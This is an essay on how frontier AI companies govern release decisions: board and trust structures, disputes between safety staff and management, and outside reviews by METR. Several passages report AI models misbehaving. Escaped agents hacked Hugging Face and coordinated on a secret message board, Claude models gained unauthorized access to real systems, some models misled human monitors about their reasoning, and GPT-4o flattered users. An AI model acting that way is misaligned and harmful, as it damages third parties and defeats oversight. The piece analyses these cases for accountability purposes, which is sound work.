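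The board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, names Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as its members. The trust fills both of their seats. According to Sharma, the committee helps oversee model safety and security. OpenAI's committee has a stronger role because it can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

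### What the share listing fixed

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes control as divided between the trust and the seven co-founders.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which elects the majority of the board. The founders' jointly owned company holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors buy Class A shares, which can never carry more than 49.9 percent of that vote. Neither the Class T share nor the Class F share gives its holder any claim on profits.

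Lichtenberg explains that if most founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and that the share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiration date. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees hold a separate class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters.

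The listing therefore protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want to fire directors for delaying a profitable model. It does much less to protect safety decisions from management, because the founders who control the 50.1 percent include the chief executive and the president. The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

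Outside shareholders will also find it hard to enforce the trust agreement in court. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL says Anthropic expected, that stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars. The voting trustees, the company itself and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

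| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | The internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who pays the assessors and can dismiss them | The company | The company; the policy gives the board and trust no say over the Responsible Scaling Officer's job |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a designated alternate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
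| Who can overrule it | The Safety and Security Committee can halt any release | The board and trust must both approve if the case relies heavily on marginal risk; otherwise the board can use its general authority over management |
| Who can replace the directors | The OpenAI Foundation can replace all of them | The trust can replace four of seven, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three |
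| Whether an outsider must be heard | Outside testing only "when available and feasible" | Only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or if the trust asks |

OpenAI's committee can block any release, but only by stepping in. Anthropic's board and trust can block a release by withholding approval, but only when management relies on a particular argument. Neither company lets its safety assessors block a release that the chief executive wants, unless Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer turns out to have an equal vote.

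### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The frameworks of the other large developers also have conditions for stopping. The table is based on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers the versions in force in December 2025.

| Company | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests |
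|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |

The conditions differ in how much they leave to judgment. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the danger. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical based on written descriptions, because it considers the science too immature for fixed numbers.

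xAI relies much more on numerical benchmarks. A number is easier for outsiders to check, but Alder's model passed a numerical limit 69 percent of the time when its team tested it with poor tools. Without a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities, a numerical threshold gives less protection than it seems to.

Amazon's framework says that when a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards." In the three lines model, this job belongs to the first line, the people who build the product. That is sensible if someone else then checks the safeguards. All twelve companies in METR's comparison include some form of accountability, but METR counts intentions to set up internal and external oversight as accountability, so its finding alone does not establish that anyone outside management can block a release.

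### When the decision-maker also answers for revenue

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final safety decision. If a release is delayed, the chief executive also has to explain the lost sales to customers and investors.

The personal financial stakes can be very large. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4 percent. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, that is about $21 billion, and a delay that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost Dario Amodei around $210 million on paper. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which reduces their personal gain, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

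Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may accept lower profits to serve a public purpose. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI. But that duty does not specify how much revenue they should give up to avoid a given risk.

A company also has to be able to afford a delay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion as of its October filing, and many of those bills would presumably still come due during a pause. Sharma proposes that before approving any launch, boards should have the chief financial officer work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and staff pay. Sharma also wants companies to name in advance who can override a pause, and to make that person record the reasons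 before the release goes ahead.

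## What happened when safety findings stood in the way of plans?

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not cite a dangerous model. Several later disputes involving OpenAI or Anthropic, however, were about safety. Most of what outsiders know about those disputes comes from the companies, former staff or anonymous sources.

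### A model that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who try out each new model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

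OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call." By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers could only advise, and the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The good results with users that outweighed the testers' advice were weak evidence against sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

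Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user numbers look good. That would give the testers' doubts much more weight, though OpenAI did not promise the testers a veto.

### A rule that held while it was affordable

Anthropic also had inconclusive evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it applied a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. These are meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic says it sometimes could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and that it added the safeguards anyway in those cases.

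No dispute over this decision is publicly known. Anthropic first published its policy in 2023, before the model existed, so staff who were unsure about Opus 4 could point to a ready-made response, which GPT-4o's testers did not have.

The launch still went ahead, and Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so the case doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been very expensive. They also had a gap, because the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders could read about the gap in August because Anthropic had included it in a Risk Report.

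### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a potentially much more disruptive commitment in the same policy. According to Williams and Freund, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic said the capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

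Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger level would help persuade governments and rivals to act together, but it found that politicians had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. It also feared that no company could build the later safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible." Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

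Competition was also a factor. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Critics replied that a company has not committed to a pause if it can cancel the commitment whenever it likes. They said that Anthropic employees had for years described the policy as binding, and that some people had made career decisions because of it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, Karnofsky (2026) answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but he concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding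 promise.

Karnofsky is right about the formal point, but that point also shows how little the promise protected against a conflict of interest. The company that would lose money from a pause could change the rule requiring one, provided its own board approved. The timing is somewhat better than in the Alder example, where managers could raise the limit after seeing their model fail. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the higher levels, and no public evidence shows that the old rule would have stopped a particular launch. But by February Anthropic believed it might be unable to build the later safeguards alone, so it had good reason to expect that keeping the promise would become costly.

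### Mythos and Model 2

Anthropic still held models back after dropping the promise. In April 2026, it introduced Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, and said the technology was too dangerous to offer to the general public. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on May 28 the company announced "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to offer models of similar ability to all customers within weeks. Safety concerns delayed access for most customers while Anthropic improved the safeguards, but Anthropic itself decided how long the delay would last.

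Model 2 is a weak example of a safety finding stopping a release, because Anthropic may never have planned to release it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that this internal model was more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company had no current plans to release it. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

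Anthropic also kept using Model 2 internally. Its researchers rely on the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The same Risk Report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low." Anthropic attributed the change to recent cyberattacks by its own models during internal tests. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm inside the company.

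### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, escaped OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange in an October 29 letter to Altman, citing The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) covers the letter.

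The account is second-hand, but if accurate, it is the clearest case on record of a product schedule overriding a safety warning. OpenAI confirmed part of the background in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), acknowledging that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. For models above a certain capability, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all testing that involves tools. It estimates that this monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives a company a reason to monitor less even when nobody intends to hide anything.

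OpenAI also reorganized its assessment of catastrophic risks, though the extent of the change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and called the move streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle separate subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk.

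Constantin worried that no single team would still have a complete view. OpenAI says all the subject leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, which would partly address that concern. Public accounts do not identify a safety finding that the reorganization suppressed or a release it sped up, so the reorganization is weak evidence that commercial plans prevailed.

### The August 2026 pause

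On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work. Right after the break-in, it had stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted that work in stages. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

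Accounts differ on the reason for the pause. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI confirmed the pause but said only that preliminary evidence showed Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The company reached that view on August 7 and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

Under its safety framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level, which was more cautious than the rule required. But some Astra training and testing continued under the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*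 (2026) adds that the company was rewriting the framework at the time, while it was deciding how to respond to a model that might trigger the rule.

OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision and did not mention any intervention by its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Staff may have had more influence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and head of safety systems, among others. If Freedman is right, the threat of departures helped slow the company down, as it had helped bring Altman back in 2023.

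Days before the announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's decision somewhat weakens the case that a company cannot pause while its competitors continue. However, the pause on models meant for release lasted only two weeks, whereas Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop until adequate safeguards were in place.

OpenAI later released Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor, as Koch and colleagues (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. In their October letter, the House Democrats wrote that OpenAI was still pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. Caution had therefore delayed some work and led to stronger safeguards, but it did not prevent Astra's release.

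### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

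The researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They denied leaking a story about Astra to the press and wrote that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. The letter and their public posts also give individual accounts:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The researchers argue that he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation.
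- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. According to the letter, senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

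According to Constantin, the House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. An employer could reasonably worry about that setting, because it deletes the record of what people shared. But its use doesn't show that the researchers shared anything confidential, and they say they did not. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied at the time.

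Even if OpenAI had good grounds, staff who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether to be safe. Korbak and colleagues say that people still at OpenAI have become afraid to speak, and they asked the company for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would help even if OpenAI is right about the three, because they would make it easier to tell a breach of confidentiality from a legitimate warning.

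Koch and colleagues, who help AI whistleblowers, stress that Altman had called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks before the firings. The firings don't prove that OpenAI has abandoned that plan, but access is much less useful if the employees who know the most are afraid to talk to the evaluators.

### Resignations and the fears of those who stayed

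More people left in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

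When someone resigns for reasons of conscience, they give up a well-paid job, which is fairly credible evidence that they are worried. But it is not evidence that they are right, and the company loses a critic who knew its systems.

Many of those who stayed were also worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safe to release. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or misled human monitors about it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

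OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a warning that also applies to Model 2.

The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the report as the complaint of a few unhappy people. However, alarmed employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so two dozen interviews aren't enough to tell how common the fears are among thousands of staff. The employees also described what executives might do, and Mills does not report a specific launch that executives forced through.

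### The cases side by side

| Case | Finding or concern | Who raised it, and their power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023 | Loss of trust in Altman; no finding about a model | The board, which could fire the chief executive | Altman returned within days, and most of the directors behind the firing left |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model's behavior "felt" slightly off | In-house testers, who could only advise | OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later |
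| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A possible weapons risk that tests could not settle | No known dispute; a written policy specified safeguards | Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Unclear thresholds and later safeguards that might be impossible to build alone | Outside critics of the change, with no formal power | Anthropic dropped the promise |
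| Mythos, spring 2026 | An ability to find and exploit serious software flaws | Anthropic itself, with full power over the release | The company delayed wide release and worked on safeguards |
| Monitoring at OpenAI, before July 2026 | Poor monitoring of new models in testing | Two employees, who reportedly warned executives | Executives reportedly put speed first; models later broke into Hugging Face |
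| OpenAI's Preparedness team, July 2026 | No specific finding known | No known internal objector | OpenAI divided the work by subject but denies disbanding the team |
| Model 2, August 2026 | A higher estimate of misalignment risk at Anthropic | No known objector | Anthropic had no release plans but used the model heavily |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI itself, possibly under pressure from staff | OpenAI paused some work and later released Astra |
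| OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | Disputed: mishandled information or work with outside safety groups | Three researchers, with no known veto | OpenAI fired them |
| Resignations, autumn 2026 | Irresponsible development, or a "broken" culture | Individual employees, who could leave | OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls |
| Staff fears, November 2026 | Internal models that are hard to control | Many employees, who could object or leave | Both companies said they might slow down |

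This table cannot show how often safety findings change plans, because managers have little reason to announce that they cancelled a risky launch and strong reason not to disclose that they overruled a tester. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update only after it had failed in public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises how much Anthropic disclosed in August, but on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst.

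Suppose safety staff and managers clash 100 times, and safety staff win 80 of the disputes. If the public learns of 5 percent of the wins and 30 percent of the 20 defeats, it will see four wins and six defeats, and may conclude that safety staff usually lose. Now suppose safety staff win just 20 disputes, but companies publicize half of those wins and only 5 percent of the 80 defeats leak. The public will see ten wins and four defeats, and may conclude that safety staff usually win.

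## What do outside reviewers find that insiders missed?

An outside reviewer with access to a company's private evidence can check the company's conclusions without waiting for a leak or a public failure. Most of the public record of such checks comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models.

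Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about risk. METR agreed with the overall conclusion in at least four, and there is no public sign that any of the five led Anthropic to change an overall conclusion. METR objected mostly to the evidence and the reasoning.

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | What Anthropic corrected |
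|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed, with three significant objections | Many points, before publication |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | It prepared a revised report |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | It prepared a revised report |
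| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Questioned the methodology | Nothing known |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, with AI not yet doubling its speed | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold | Nothing known |

### Right answers with weak support

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting the training data of future models. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

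Anthropic published two reviews alongside its sabotage risk report, one by its own staff and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and the internal review, sent written questions and interviewed key Anthropic employees. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic about each of the nine kinds of sabotage in the report but thought some of the general arguments were weak. For example, people could still trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could not carry out very complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick has little to do with being capable.

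An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant. The final version listed 12, 3 of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. METR had therefore removed at least 12 of the original issues, and it says the published report addressed many of them. Anyone who compares only the final documents will miss most of the review's effect on the report.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more, partly because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

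By May, METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

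The miscount probably matters less than the small sample. Suppose Alder asks 20 engineers whether its model could do a colleague's job. Nineteen say no, one leaves the question blank, and Alder wrongly reports 20 noes. Even if all 20 had said no, up to 14 percent of all Alder's engineers might still think the model could do the job, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 200 noes, that upper limit would fall to about 1.5 percent.

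METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. In March, METR similarly said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

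This is a problem for anyone using such reviews to decide whether to release a model. A board that asked for METR's opinion the day before launch would not have had those weeks of experience. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Updates*. But testing what a model can do is different from reviewing the company's whole argument.

In both March and May, METR separately reviewed Anthropic's original report and the company's revision of it, and it recommends that readers use the review of the original. If METR had reviewed only the revisions, outsiders would have had a much harder time learning what Anthropic got wrong on its own.

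### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report led to two more reviews. The company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low," though The Next Web quotes it as saying its arguments probably still supported "very low." Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026) covers it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a challenge to the report's methodology.

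METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research and drew on much more private data. The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two versions of Anthropic's report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested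 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The exact figure matters because a doubling can help trigger the outside review that Anthropic's policy requires. But nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false. But the staff who wrote the private version knew how close the company was to the threshold, and the public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

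### An incident found while preparing for a review

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions.

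That scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while assembling material to share with METR, then scanned it and found the incident.

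Anthropic's employees, not METR, found the incident, because they had to put together the files for an outside reviewer. Companies often discover accounting errors in the same way when preparing for an audit. This benefit of outside review is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the reviewer's findings.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

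Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. If the search had only an 80 percent chance of catching each such incident, it would still catch all four about 41 percent of the time. Claude also never reviewed the 98 percent of transcripts that the first pass did not flag.

Outside testers have also discovered dangerous behavior themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI reported this on August 4, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside a second AISI report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also shows that outside testing can be dangerous. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard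 practice at the time but has since changed, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general releases were off.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

On August 26, 2026, two reports appeared on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research.

Outsiders already knew from an OpenAI talk on August 5 that the agents had worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent report made the scale much clearer. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, when people had previously believed it was one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files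 on the board.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* focuses much more on the company's defenses. It includes a plan to secure the research network, monitor more of the models' reasoning, improve alignment training and centralize the response to incidents. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This conclusion favors the company, and METR and Redwood could not query the model involved to test it.

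| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The incident, OpenAI's defenses and its plans | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Who set the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI, which asked for a review of July 7 to 13 |
| Access | The company's own staff and records | Six days on site, without use of the model |
| Power to cut text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers disclosed whether it had removed anything important |

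In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, confirms that OpenAI chose those seven days in July. The choice is reasonable for studying the attack, since many of the key events happened then. But it leaves out the months before, when two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. An investigation of the agents' behavior that week could not establish whether managers had put the product schedule ahead of safety.

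A METR employee and a Redwood employee have since spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system for detecting misaligned behavior, and METR reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. These are probably the clearest examples of outsiders finding problems that insiders had missed, because the testers looked for faults in the system itself and did not have to rely on a company's written account.

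### Who can block or redact a review

The terms of METR's October 2026 review let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the text, according to Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change any of their conclusions.

Sixteen days later, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated right to redact was narrower than in October, because it covered only non-public information. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the reviewers could share their main conclusions freely,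 and it lists which important evidence they could and could not discuss.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to a reviewer's freedom, because a company that shows reviewers more has more to redact. The October reviewers had only the Risk Report, while the November team had seen extensive internal data, much of it presumably valuable to competitors.

A company's veto over publication can do more damage than redactions, even if the company never uses it. Reviewers may soften a draft to get it published, and if the company blocks a review, the public may never learn that the review existed. If METR can disclose important redactions, readers at least know that something is missing.

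METR now commonly discloses whether redacted information was important to its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, assessed how likely the companies' internal AI agents were to start running outside the companies' control. The report came with a statement that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. METR and Redwood made a similar statement about the Hugging Face investigation (opening reposted by beSpacific, 2026).

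Companies have good reasons to redact. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If publishing that information would speed up a race toward dangerous models, it could make everyone less safe. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's much smaller redactions to the first sabotage report and found them justified on balance. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

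But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep secret information that would help other developers, so outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular cut. They also cannot check METR's interpretation of the missing evidence. This matters because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together.

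In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Published evidence lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, and lets outside scientists join the discussion without relying on a company's account. It also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

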